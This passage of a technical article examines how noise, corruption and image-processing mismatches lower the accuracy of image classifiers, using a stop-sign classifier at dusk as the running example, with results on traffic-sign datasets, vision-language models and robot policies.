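Here x is the list of pixel values, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w · x means multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding the results. The classifier outputs "stop" when the difference is positive. The decision boundary is the set of pictures for which the difference is zero, and it is flat for a linear classifier.

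Let x₀ be a clean picture of a stop sign that the classifier labels correctly. Its distance from the boundary is

d = (w · x₀ + b) / |w|

where |w| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Distances between pictures work the same way: square the difference at each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.

Noise ε changes the score difference by w · ε. If the noise is Gaussian and independent with standard deviation σ, this change is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ|w|. The label flips when the change is below −d|w|. Dividing both sides by σ|w| turns the condition into one about a standard normal variable, so

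error rate = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that such a variable falls below t. The formula makes errors increase abruptly with noise. For a picture 0.233 from the boundary, the error rate is about 2 in a million at σ = 0.05, 1 percent at σ = 0.1 and 12 percent at σ = 0.2. A classifier may therefore seem safe in early dusk and fail with a few stops less light.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used the formula in reverse in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If a linear classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy copies of a picture wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, away from the picture. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which has 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is about σ√3072, or 5.5, away. The classifier therefore labels 99 percent of the noisy copies correctly, even though an error exists more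 than 20 times closer to the original picture.

Random noise spreads over all 3,072 directions, so it moves the image very little in any one of them. It typically moves the image only 0.1 along the direction that leads straight to the boundary. Someone who knows that direction can put the whole change into it. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the pixel values, alters each by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. This is why an adversarial example can look identical to the original while a picture with harmless noise looks grainy.

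Rectifiers and stale statistics add an effect that the linear formula lacks. Suppose they push the score difference towards the wrong class by an average amount equivalent to a distance m. The error rate becomes

Φ(−(d − m)/σ)

Noise can move a stop sign image across the classifier's decision boundary and change its label. If the clean image is a distance d from the boundary, the noise moves it toward the boundary by an average shift m plus a normally distributed random part with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With d = 0.233 and σ = 0.1, increasing m from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of a wrong label from 1 percent to 9 percent. Unlike the random part, the shift is similar in every frame, so voting over several frames can't correct the label if m exceeds d.

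### How closely real networks follow the formula

A real network has a curved boundary, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still holds. They used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cars, birds and ships. For each test picture, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1 percent of the noisy copies. Then they searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's penalty.

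Most pictures lay close to the linear prediction, d = 2.33σ, both for networks trained on clean pictures and for networks trained with Gaussian noise. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, whose errors were further away than the formula predicts. The search can miss the nearest error and so overestimate the distance, and the experiment capped distances at 1.

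At σ = 0.08, the ImageNet network labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, which roughly agrees with the 0.189 found by the search. But when the researchers allowed any wrong label, they found an error at only 0.024, labelled "indri" (a lemur). A flat boundary that close would put about 38 percent of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so the boundary probably curves sharply there. The formula describes typical distances and can be badly wrong for a single picture.

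Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that requires no assumption about the shape of the boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let μ be the fraction of noisy copies that the network gets wrong, with μ below one half. The theorem gives a minimum for the fraction of noisy copies that lie within a distance r of some error:

fraction within r ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With μ = 1 percent and σ = 0.1, at least half the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 0.47. A flat boundary gives exactly these values, and with any other shape errors are at least as close, because among all regions that contain 1 percent of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary has the fewest copies near it.

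This bound concerns the distance from noisy pictures to errors, whereas the earlier formula starts from the clean picture. To compare the bound with real networks, the researchers took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for errors around every copy. All five networks they tested were already near the limit, so the distances can grow substantially only if the error rate in noise falls. To raise the median distance from 0.23 to 0.5 at σ = 0.1, a network would have to cut its error rate in noise from 1 percent to about 3 in 10 million.

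A network that resists small changes to clean pictures is not guaranteed to do better in noise. One exception comes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small changes very well, but in noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2 percent of digits correctly, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. When random pixels were turned black, it scored 27.5 percent, compared with 81.4 percent. The digits are almost purely black and white, and the network had apparently learned to round each pixel to one or the other. Rounding erases small changes, so the network's response is far from linear. But if the cut-off is at 0.5, noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about 5 percent of the pixels across it, and rounding turns each of those into the opposite colour. Photographs of road signs have many intermediate tones, so rounding would destroy much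 of the picture.

Nearby errors can occur even when training data is plentiful and the labels are exact, as Kindermans and Staats (2022) showed in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They generated pictures of curves and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself, which a program can determine exactly. After 66 million training pictures, the network was 98.75 percent accurate, and its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard cases, such as curves that barely cross. But pixel changes of length 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86 percent and caused mistakes even on obvious curves.

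They then searched for errors by changing the curve itself, so that every altered picture was one the generator could have produced. Accuracy stayed at 94.8 percent. Training with pixel noise removed most of the errors from pixel changes, and those that remained were usually close to the true dividing line between the classes. In this task, the network failed on easy pictures mainly because altering the pixels took them outside its training distribution. Real photographs don't allow such a clean test because nobody has a program that computes their true labels.

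### Lost information and mismatch

Noise can destroy information, so that no classifier could recover the label, or it can leave the information in a form that the classifier never trained on. To estimate how much each contributes, compare the clean-trained network with one trained on noisy pictures. Write A_clean for the clean-trained network's accuracy on clean pictures, A_noisy for its accuracy in noise, and A_ref for the accuracy of the noise-trained network in the same noise. Then

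A_clean − A_noisy = (A_clean − A_ref) + (A_ref − A_noisy)

The difference in the first bracket estimates the lost information by measuring how much noise worsens the performance of even a network trained on noisy images. The second bracket measures the mismatch.

Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 95 percent accurate on clean pictures. A network trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.15 scored 77.5 percent, so 17.5 points of the drop can be attributed to lost information. They plot the clean-trained network's accuracy in noise but don't print a figure for this σ, so the loss from mismatch can't be stated exactly. Their ImageNet results allow the full calculation, as do Yin and colleagues' results. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues, 2026) also allows it, with an experiment in which salt-and-pepper noise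 turned a fifth of the pixels in each test picture black or white.

| Experiment | A_clean | A_noisy | A_ref | Lost information (points) | Mismatch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues: ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 75.9 | 40.3 | 67.5 | 8.4 | 27.2 |
| Yin and colleagues: ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 76.2 | 44.9 | 69.6 | 6.7 | 24.6 |
| Yin and colleagues: CIFAR-10, shot noise | 96.3 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 3.9 | 24.6 |
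| Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues: CIFAR-10, salt-and-pepper noise | about 93 | about 25 | about 91 | about 2 | about 66 |

In all four cases, mismatch accounts for at least three quarters of the drop. Its effect is especially large for salt-and-pepper noise, probably because four fifths of the pixels are unchanged and still show the object, while the isolated black and white dots are unlike anything in a clean training set. The first three rows average over five strengths of noise, and all four use synthetic noise, so the proportions may differ for a real camera.

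Even these estimates of lost information are probably too high, because a noise-trained network is not the best possible classifier of noisy pictures. At σ = 0.15, the CIFAR-10 network was right on 99.9 percent of its noisy training pictures but only 77.5 percent of the test pictures. This gap suggests that it memorised much of its training set, and that more data or better training would raise its test score. The estimates could instead be too low if the clean-trained network is further below its own optimum, but that network could improve by at most 5 points, compared with 22.5 for the noise-trained one.

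In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) studied this shortfall. The data processing inequality is a theorem that processing a picture cannot add information about its label, so a perfect classifier would gain nothing from a denoiser. They proved that a classifier with limited training data can gain from one, even when its training and test pictures have the same noise.

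The proof uses two classes of points with Gaussian noise and a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average. With 2,000 dimensions, 1,000 training examples per class and class averages three standard deviations apart, the formula gives an error rate of 10.6 percent. Projecting the points onto 1,000 dimensions that preserve the difference between the classes lowers the error rate to 8.8 percent. A classifier that knew the true averages would err 6.7 percent of the time, 3.9 percentage points less than the trained classifier in 2,000 dimensions. Using the trained classifier as the reference would count that avoidable error as lost information.

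Their experiments support this. They trained ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it with the same noise, at σ = 0.25 and 0.4. Denoising the pictures first, in both training and testing, lowered the error rate. The denoiser had learned what pictures generally look like from 15,000 separate clean ones, but it could not recover information that the noise had erased from a particular picture.

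The estimate of lost information also depends on which network is used as the reference. On CIFAR-10 with shot noise, Ford and colleagues' network trained on Gaussian noise up to σ = 0.1 scored 91.8 percent, while one trained up to σ = 0.4 scored 84.6 percent. The estimated loss is about 3 points with the first network and 10 with the second, on the same test pictures. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) compares several kinds of noise and finds that networks do best on the kind they trained on. A fair reference for the stop-sign classifier would therefore need training pictures with the noise of the car's own camera.

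Later models show that older networks left some of the information in pictures unused. On a version of CIFAR-10 corrupted by noise, blur, weather and other effects, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network averaged 83 percent accuracy. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports 93.4 percent for a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and 95.0 percent when the researchers combined its ordinary predictions with predictions averaged over added noise. The comparison doesn't isolate noise, because the benchmark includes other corruptions and CLIP's much larger training set probably contained many imperfect pictures. But no classifier can recover information that is no longer in a picture, so many of the pictures the older network got wrong must still have been recognisable.

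## How much accuracy is lost on traffic signs and other images

In the experiments on ordinary photographs, Gaussian or shot noise lowered the accuracy of networks trained on clean images by about 29 to 36 percentage points. The loss on road signs could be smaller, because designers gave them bold shapes and colours that are easy to tell apart, or larger, because a distant sign covers only a few hundred pixels, leaving few over which to average out the noise.

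### Which corruptions do the most damage

In *CURE-TSR* (2017), Temel, Kwon and colleagues trained seven simple classifiers on 7,292 clean pictures from Belgian streets. Each picture showed one sign cropped from a video frame, and the signs were of 14 types, including stop. The team then used video-effects software to apply 12 kinds of corruption at five levels, with 3,334 test pictures for each combination. The most modern classifier was a neural network with two convolutional layers, which is tiny by current standards. The scores are therefore mainly of historical interest, but the differences between corruptions are still informative.

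Simulated codec errors displace parts of the picture, as a faulty video decoder would. They lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 30 points at the mildest level and at least 46 at the most severe. They can push a sign partly or wholly out of its crop, so even a person would fail on some of these pictures. Severe blur and severe overexposure each lowered accuracy by at least 27 points. Even the most severe darkening lowered it by only a few points.

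The result for darkening is a misleading guide to how the classifiers perform at dusk. Every classifier first rescaled the brightness values of its input, which almost exactly undoes artificial darkening but can't correct the lower signal-to-noise ratio of a real picture taken at dusk.

Temel and colleagues applied noise separately, to normally lit pictures. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, roughly in a straight line for the neural network. They show this decline only in a graph, but they rank noise as less harmful than codec errors, overexposure and the two kinds of blur. They think those four do the most harm because they remove or displace the shapes in the picture.

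Noise ranked higher in a later study, *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (2022), in which Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues simulated 13 camera failures, in 103 variants, on pictures of German, Belgian and Italian signs. They tested how well three networks (AlexNet, MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3) sorted the signs into only eight or nine broad groups. On clean pictures, the best single network scored 99.35 percent on the German signs, 99.72 percent on the Belgian and 96.03 percent on the Italian.

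The most harmful failures were a broken lens, ice on the lens, wrong brightness and noise. Banding, which adds lines across the picture, lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 4.7 points on the German signs. Uncorrected chromatic aberration, which leaves coloured halos around edges, lowered the accuracy of the most robust network on each dataset very little.

The two studies can't show whether noise is worse than blur, because noise and blur have no common scale. Each team chose its own range of strengths, and a study that tests strong noise and mild blur will find noise more harmful. The studies also used different types of noise. Atif and colleagues used speckle noise, whose strength is proportional to brightness, to represent a failure of the ISP's noise reduction. If a white letter is nine times as bright as the red paint around it, speckle gives it nine times as much noise, whereas shot noise would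 give it three times as much.

In this study, AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks (2012), did best under noise, ice, rain, a broken lens and wrong brightness. Atif and colleagues looked at which parts of a sign most influenced each network's answer. For AlexNet, these parts were scattered over the sign, but for InceptionV3 they were mostly in one area that a single scratch could cover. This difference explains the result for a broken lens better than the result for noise, which affects every part of the sign.

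### Missed signs and distant signs

Naming a sign in a cropped picture is easier than finding it in a whole video frame. For a 2017 competition, student teams wrote programs that had to do both. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) analysed the four best programs. The videos came from Belgian streets and a simulated city, and had the same 12 kinds of corruption as the cropped pictures, except that the simulated videos had no haze.

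The analysis measured precision, the share of reported signs that matched a real one, and recall, the share of real signs that the program found. Over all conditions, the winning program had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.32, so it missed about two thirds of the signs. Under severe conditions, precision fell by 0.17 on average and recall by 0.28, so the programs lost more through missed signs than through false alarms. For a stop sign, a miss may be as dangerous as the answer "yield", since the car gets no instruction to stop either way.

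Unlike the clean-trained stop-sign classifier, these programs were also trained on videos that included the corruptions, and the winning team used different processing for different corruptions. The losses remained despite this preparation, so they include signs that the corruption had actually hidden.

All four programs did worse on smaller signs, and size still matters for current models. TS-1M, the collection of over a million sign pictures, has a separate low-clarity test for signs with crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide appears 30 pixels wide from 50 m away. A car travelling at 54 km/h covers that distance in about 3.3 seconds.

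Zhao and colleagues tested 19 models of three kinds. Supervised models had learned from labelled photographs before their training on signs. Self-supervised models had learned from photographs without labels, for instance by filling in hidden patches. Vision-language models had learned from pictures paired with text. The table gives the percentage accuracy of eight of the 19 models.

| Model | Kind | Full test set | Low-clarity signs | Loss (points) |
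|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Supervised | 94.3 | 90.9 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 92.6 | 87.7 | 4.9 |
| Vision Transformer | Supervised | 92.4 | 86.2 | 6.2 |
| SimMIM | Self-supervised | 94.0 | 90.0 | 4.0 |
| MAE | Self-supervised | 91.6 | 83.3 | 8.3 |
| CLIP | Vision-language | 95.3 | 93.1 | 2.2 |
| BLIP | Vision-language | 94.5 | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA | Vision-language | 94.1 | 89.3 | 4.8 |

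CLIP lost the least accuracy of the 19 models, and MAE lost the most. The full test set also contains the small signs, so the gap between small and large signs is wider than the table shows. Accuracy probably falls more on rare signs than on common ones. With every class weighted equally, ResNet-50's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 85.7 to 75.5 percent.

Zhao and colleagues credit the vision-language models' lead to their knowledge of text, which may compensate for missing detail. The table only partly supports this, because LLaVA also learned from text but lost about as much as ResNet-50. Network design doesn't explain the differences either, since CLIP, MAE and the supervised Vision Transformer use the same size and type of visual network but lost between 2.2 and 8.3 points. CLIP's much larger and more varied set of training pictures is at least as likely an explanation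 as its training on text.

Low clarity is also a different problem from noise. The training half of TS-1M also contains small signs, so most of this loss probably comes from missing detail rather than mismatch. But noise makes small signs even harder to classify. A sign at 50 m covers 16 percent as many pixels as it does at 20 m. If each pixel is equally noisy, the average over a whole letter has 2.5 times as much noise at 50 m as at 20 m.

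The vision-language models did well only after training on signs. Before that training, CLIP got 6.6 percent of the test pictures right and BLIP 14.3 percent when choosing from only the names of the 454 classes. These models also take text as input, which can differ from the text used in training. A version of CLIP trained on class names alone scored 95.5 percent when tested with the same names. Its score fell to 67.4 percent when Zhao and colleagues added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule to each name. That loss of 28 points, with no change to the pictures, is far larger than any loss in the table.

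### Comparing models on general images

A standard test for ordinary photographs is ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It includes each corruption at five severities, and ResNet-50 scored 39.2 percent on it.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would give the hard ones more influence on the result. ImageNet-C avoids this by dividing each model's errors by those of a reference model, AlexNet. If E(c, s) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

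CE_c = [sum over s of E_model(c, s)] / [sum over s of E_reference(c, s)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE_c over all corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

This score mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy, because a model that makes few errors on clean pictures starts with a lower E. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the formula to vision-language models, with Google's Gemma 3 as the reference. InternVL3.5-8B had a much better mCE than Gemma, 81 compared with 100, but the paper's other results imply that it lost more accuracy to corruption, an average of 3.3 points compared with Gemma's 2.8. Its mCE was better because it answered 89.1 percent of the clean questions correctly, compared with 85.3 percent for Gemma. The drop from a model's own clean score is a better measure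 of how much a camera will reduce its accuracy.

### Noise in vision-language models

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 4 to 30 billion parameters each. They applied 42 corruptions to the pictures, each at three severities, and seven simple changes such as flipping, for a total of 133 settings. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the pictures. With clean pictures, the nine models in the main comparison got 85 to 91 percent right on a sample of 869 questions from the MMBench benchmark.

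The table gives the average accuracy loss in each family, in points, at the highest severity. Pixelation makes the picture blocky, and upsampling enlarges it by interpolation.

| Model family | Shot noise | Pixelation | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 | 6.1 | 28.7 |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 32.1 |

Upsampling lowered accuracy the most for every model, by up to 34 points. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, lowered it by 23 to 29 points. Saxena and colleagues suspect that both disturb the small patches these models divide a picture into. Noise lowered accuracy much less, although the drop differed by more than a factor of two between model families.

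How well the networks handled noise depends on its type, because the severities were not comparable. The strongest Gaussian noise had a σ of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark sets shot noise by a number that runs from 25 (mildest) to 5 (most severe). If this is the number of photons per white pixel, as is common in such software, σ at mid-grey runs from 0.14 to 0.32. The mildest shot noise would then be stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise, and the most severe would exceed the 0.22 calculated earlier for a pixel with ten electrons. If so, a loss of 5 to 13 points is a good result. The older ImageNet networks lost more than 30 points in Gaussian noise, though on a different task.

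The difference in task matters because multiple-choice questions limit how far a score can fall. The nine models answered about 41 percent of the MMBench questions correctly without any picture, by using the wording and guessing. Saxena and colleagues therefore also divide each loss by the accuracy gained from having the picture. By this measure, the strongest shot noise removed 29 percent of what Gemma gained from the pictures and about 11 percent of what the Qwen models gained.

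Pictures mattered much less on a second benchmark, MMMU-Pro, where they raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by only 7 points. Its average score was slightly higher with corrupted pictures than with clean ones, but this is hardly evidence of robustness, because a model that relies little on a picture can't lose much when the picture gets worse. A model classifying a road sign has no question text to help it.

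Neither size nor extra reasoning reliably made the models more robust. Under the most severe shot noise, the InternVL model with 4 billion parameters lost 12.7 points and the one with 8 billion lost 13.7. Two Qwen models that reason at length before answering lost an average of 1.8 and 3.0 points over all 133 settings, while the ordinary versions of the same size lost about 1.9 and 2.5. It is not surprising that reasoning didn't reliably help, since a model can reason only about what its visual part passes on. But all 11 models are fairly small, and the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial ones.

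### Damage that people hardly notice

It isn't safe to judge whether a camera is good enough for a classifier by looking at its pictures, because classifiers can fail on pictures that people find easy to understand. Glass blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, lowered the accuracy of the nine vision-language models by an average of 8.1 points at its lowest severity, when the picture still looks fairly clear. That is a larger drop than most of the other corruptions caused at their highest severity. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points.

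Glass blur did less harm at higher severities. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the lowest, 5.6 at the middle and 4.1 at the highest. This is probably due to how the software creates the blur. It normally shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the picture, and only the smoothing differed between the three levels. Stronger smoothing removes more of the sharp false detail that the shuffling creates. If this is right, the models were reacting to false edges, as a classifier does in noise, while a person mostly notices the loss of sharpness.

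In 30 percent of model-corruption pairs on MMBench, the accuracy loss did not rise steadily with severity. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since a difference of about one point means little with 869 questions. The glass-blur pattern is unlikely to be chance because it appeared in all the families for which Saxena and colleagues give the three levels.

The sign videos have five levels of corruption, set by human judgement. Level 1 does not affect how well a person can see the signs, while level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see. On signs cropped from these videos, the steepest loss of accuracy from codec errors came at level 1, as did the steepest loss from rain for several classifiers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because a person watching the video can find a displaced sign elsewhere in the frame. Still, an inspector who approved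 level 1 by eye would have missed a large loss of accuracy.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. At the lowest severity, corruption turned 1.8 percent of the vision-language models' answers on MMBench from right to wrong and 1.1 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, although nearly 3 percent of the answers had changed between right and wrong. In a car, such changes could make a sign's label flicker from one frame to the next.

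### From a wrong answer to a failed task

In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how degraded images affect robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, they varied one image property at a time, such as exposure, noise or the number of bits, and measured how often the robot completed its task.

When noise was the only change, with brightness restored to normal, most policies tolerated a little noise but got worse rapidly from a moderate level onward. The linear formula predicts a similar abrupt rise in errors. Policies that also predict future video frames failed earlier and more sharply. On the harder of two simulated benchmarks, one ordinary policy still partly succeeded under strong noise, while one video-predicting policy failed almost completely. Both had trained with varied lighting and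 textures, which evidently did not protect them from strong noise.

Exposure mattered more than noise, and the number of bits mattered least. Ordinary policies kept working with only three bits, or eight brightness levels, per colour. Liu and colleagues found something similar in a separate experiment with artificial haze. They mixed 5 percent of the original picture with 95 percent light grey, which leaves only about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels, and a policy called PI-0 still completed 66.5 percent of its tasks. So a policy can often cope with very low contrast if the picture has no noise, but a picture taken at dusk has both low contrast and noise.

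The haze lowered success rates much more on longer tasks. PI-0 succeeded in 78 to 84 percent of attempts on three sets of shorter tasks but in only 22 percent on the set of long ones. A robot has more chances to make an error during a long task, and if it drops an object, it may not get another attempt. A drive past many signs is similar, since one missed stop sign can cause a crash.

On a real two-armed robot with fixed camera-pipeline settings, a newer policy, PI-0.5, completed 76.5 percent of its attempts at four tasks in normal light and none in low light. In the simulated benchmarks, low light had reduced the same policy's success from 96.8 to 59.6 percent and from 70.9 to 51.2 percent. The simulations were not necessarily wrong, since their light levels were not matched to those in the robot tests, but their results would have given little warning of a complete failure.

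Much of the information was still in the camera's data. When the team replaced the fixed image processing with learned processing, the same policy completed 66.5 percent of its attempts in low light. The learned processing also merged six frames, which reduces noise, so the gain does not come only from a better match with the policy's training images.

### Applying the results to a car at dusk

Most of these losses were measured on good pictures that software had corrupted. Temel and colleagues checked whether results from their simulated city matched those from the Belgian videos. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of results come in the same order, was 0.92 for recall and 0.78 for precision. They conclude that tests in a simulator can predict robustness in similar real scenes. But the software had added the same artificial rain and noise to both sets of videos. The agreement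 therefore shows that a simulated street can replace a filmed one, but it doesn't test whether artificial noise has the same effect as noise from a camera. Baek and colleagues measured a 54-point loss with a real camera, but this doesn't settle the question because the loss includes the effects of brightness and blur.

Accuracy on cropped pictures also leaves out the signs that a car's detector misses. In TS-1M, each sign's position came from human labeling or existing annotations, so the classifier always received a well-framed picture. If a car's detector finds 70 percent of the noisy signs and the classifier reads 90 percent of those correctly, the system reads only 63 percent of all the noisy signs correctly. The real figure may be lower, because the detector may crop signs badly in a noisy frame.

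A moving car also sees each sign many times, so single-picture scores could understate how well it recognizes signs. Atif and colleagues tested this by giving their classifiers three pictures of the same sign and training a second program to combine the answers. On the German signs, this raised accuracy to 100 percent for clean pictures and for six of the failures, including blur, dirt and dead pixels. Accuracy did not improve significantly for noise, ice, wrong brightness or a broken lens. Three pictures should have helped if noise caused only random errors, so the result fits the earlier explanation that noise also pushes a network's scores in a consistent direction. Another possible reason is that the combining program had learned only from answers to clean pictures.

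Finally, some test pictures may be too similar to the training pictures. The TS-1M split keeps altered copies of a picture together, but not necessarily different frames of the same sign. One of the collection's sources, the German recognition benchmark, contains 30-frame sequences of a single sign as the car approaches. A split by picture can put one frame in the training set and the next in the test set. The German detection benchmark avoids this by keeping all pictures of a physical sign together. The internet pictures used to train models such as CLIP may also include some of the public test pictures.

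Such overlap inflates the score on clean images, but it could make the measured loss of accuracy either too small or too large. A network that has memorised a particular sign might still recognise it through the noise, which would make the loss look too small. If the noise prevents the match with the memorised picture, the network loses an advantage it would not have on a new road, and the loss looks too large.

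## Resizing, decoding and compression on the way to the classifier

A team could train its sign classifier on noisy pictures from the exact camera in the car and still have a mismatch. Before a picture reaches the classifier, software decodes it, rearranges its colours, resizes it and rescales its pixel values. If the car's software does any of this differently from the training software, the classifier receives different values for the same scene. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) isolated this kind of distribution shift by running 1,488 raw microscope and drone images through 12 versions of an image processor, so that any difference between the versions of a picture came from the processing alone.

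These mismatches are easy to miss because the program still runs when the network's input array has the right size but the wrong contents. Engineers can spend weeks or even months finding such a fault, according to *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021). A single pixel on a stop sign, with red 200, green 30 and blue 40 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can illustrate the main mismatches.

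### Decoding the file and ordering the colours

A JPEG file stores the strengths of cosine waves instead of pixel values. The encoder divides the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of these waves and rounds their strengths. The decoder adds the waves up to get pixel values. This sum takes most of the decoding time, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, so some libraries use a faster, slightly less exact method. The results may differ by only one brightness level, so a pixel might come out as 201, 30, 40 instead of 200, 30, 40.

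Differences in how phones decode a JPEG can change a classifier's answer. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran the same network on the same JPEG files on five phones. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones decoded the files differently from the other three. For 0.64 percent of the pictures, some phones gave a right answer and others a wrong one. The disagreements disappeared when the researchers used PNG, a format that preserves exact pixel values, so the phones' processors had not caused them.

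Video hardware often delivers colour as one brightness value and two colour values instead of red, green and blue. The common NV12 format keeps a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for every four pixels. It needs 12 bits per pixel instead of 24, but converting back to red, green and blue can't recover the exact colours. Near the edge of a stop sign, the colours of the red paint and white border blend slightly.

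A wrong channel order does more damage. Some libraries and networks list the colours as red, green, blue and others as blue, green, red. A mix-up turns the sign's pixel from 200, 30, 40 into 40, 30, 200, which is a strong blue. The shapes stay the same, so the classifier can still recognise many objects. When Qiu and colleagues reversed the order for several ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell by 7 to 19 percent. The loss could be larger for road signs, because colour helps distinguish them.

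A wrong channel order has no effect on greyscale pictures, because their three colour values are equal. Temel and colleagues mention that some of the pictures in LISA, a US sign dataset, came from the greyscale sensors of an Audi A8. Others came from different equipment, including a Canon compact camera, so a single training set can mix capture systems. When converted to grey with the standard brightness weights, the stop-sign pixel becomes about 82 in all three channels, and blue or green paint could give the same value. Training on both colour and grey pictures may make a classifier rely less on colour, but a test set with many grey pictures would understate the damage from a wrong channel order.

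### Resizing

Most classifiers need pictures of a fixed size, so software resizes each picture by calculating new pixels from the old ones. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest old pixel. Bilinear resizing averages the closest four, with more weight on the nearer ones. When either method shrinks a picture a lot, it skips most of the old pixels, and fine patterns turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Software can prevent most aliasing by averaging over a wider area, so that every old pixel contributes to the new picture.

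The choice also affects how much noise reaches the classifier. Suppose the software shrinks a frame to an eighth of its width and height, so each new pixel replaces a block of 64. Averaging all 64 cuts independent noise to an eighth. Plain bilinear resizing uses only the four pixels in the middle of the block, which cuts the noise to half. If σ is 0.2 in the camera's frame, the classifier receives noise of 0.1 with bilinear resizing and 0.025 with averaging. For the linear classifier described earlier, with a picture 0.233 from the decision boundary, the error rate is 1 percent at 0.1 and practically zero at 0.025. The difference is smaller if the ISP has left correlated noise. Filter width doesn't matter when the software enlarges a picture, as it would with a small crop of a distant sign.

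Widely used libraries shrink images differently. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) used several of them to shrink a picture of a circle by a factor of eight. Pillow, a Python imaging library, widened its filter. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not with their default settings, and their results resembled nearest-neighbour resizing. A team can change filters unintentionally by switching frameworks. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), PyTorch relies on Pillow, TensorFlow has its own code and the older framework Caffe uses OpenCV.

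Older versions of PyTorch could resize the same picture differently depending on whether it arrived as a Pillow image or as a plain array of numbers. An older manual page for *Resize* advises developers to use the same type in training and in service, because the difference may significantly affect a network's performance. Since version 0.17, PyTorch has widened the filter for both types by default, so upgrading from an older version can change a classifier's input even if nobody edits the code.

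To measure how much a resizing mismatch lowers accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one resizing method at a time and tested it with others. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

| Resizing in training | Tested with Pillow bilinear | Tested with OpenCV bilinear | Tested with Pillow nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 76.6 | 75.3 | 72.2 |
| OpenCV bilinear | 75.8 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
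| Pillow nearest | 74.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Random choice for each picture | 76.2 | 76.4 | 75.9 |

Switching from Pillow's bilinear resizing to OpenCV's lowered the score by 1.2 points. A network trained on Pillow's smooth pictures lost 4.4 points on jagged ones, while one trained on jagged pictures lost only 1.1 on smooth ones. This resembles the effect of noise, since a network trained on smooth pictures doesn't learn to ignore false detail. Randomly mixing the resizing methods during training removed most of the differences with almost no downside.

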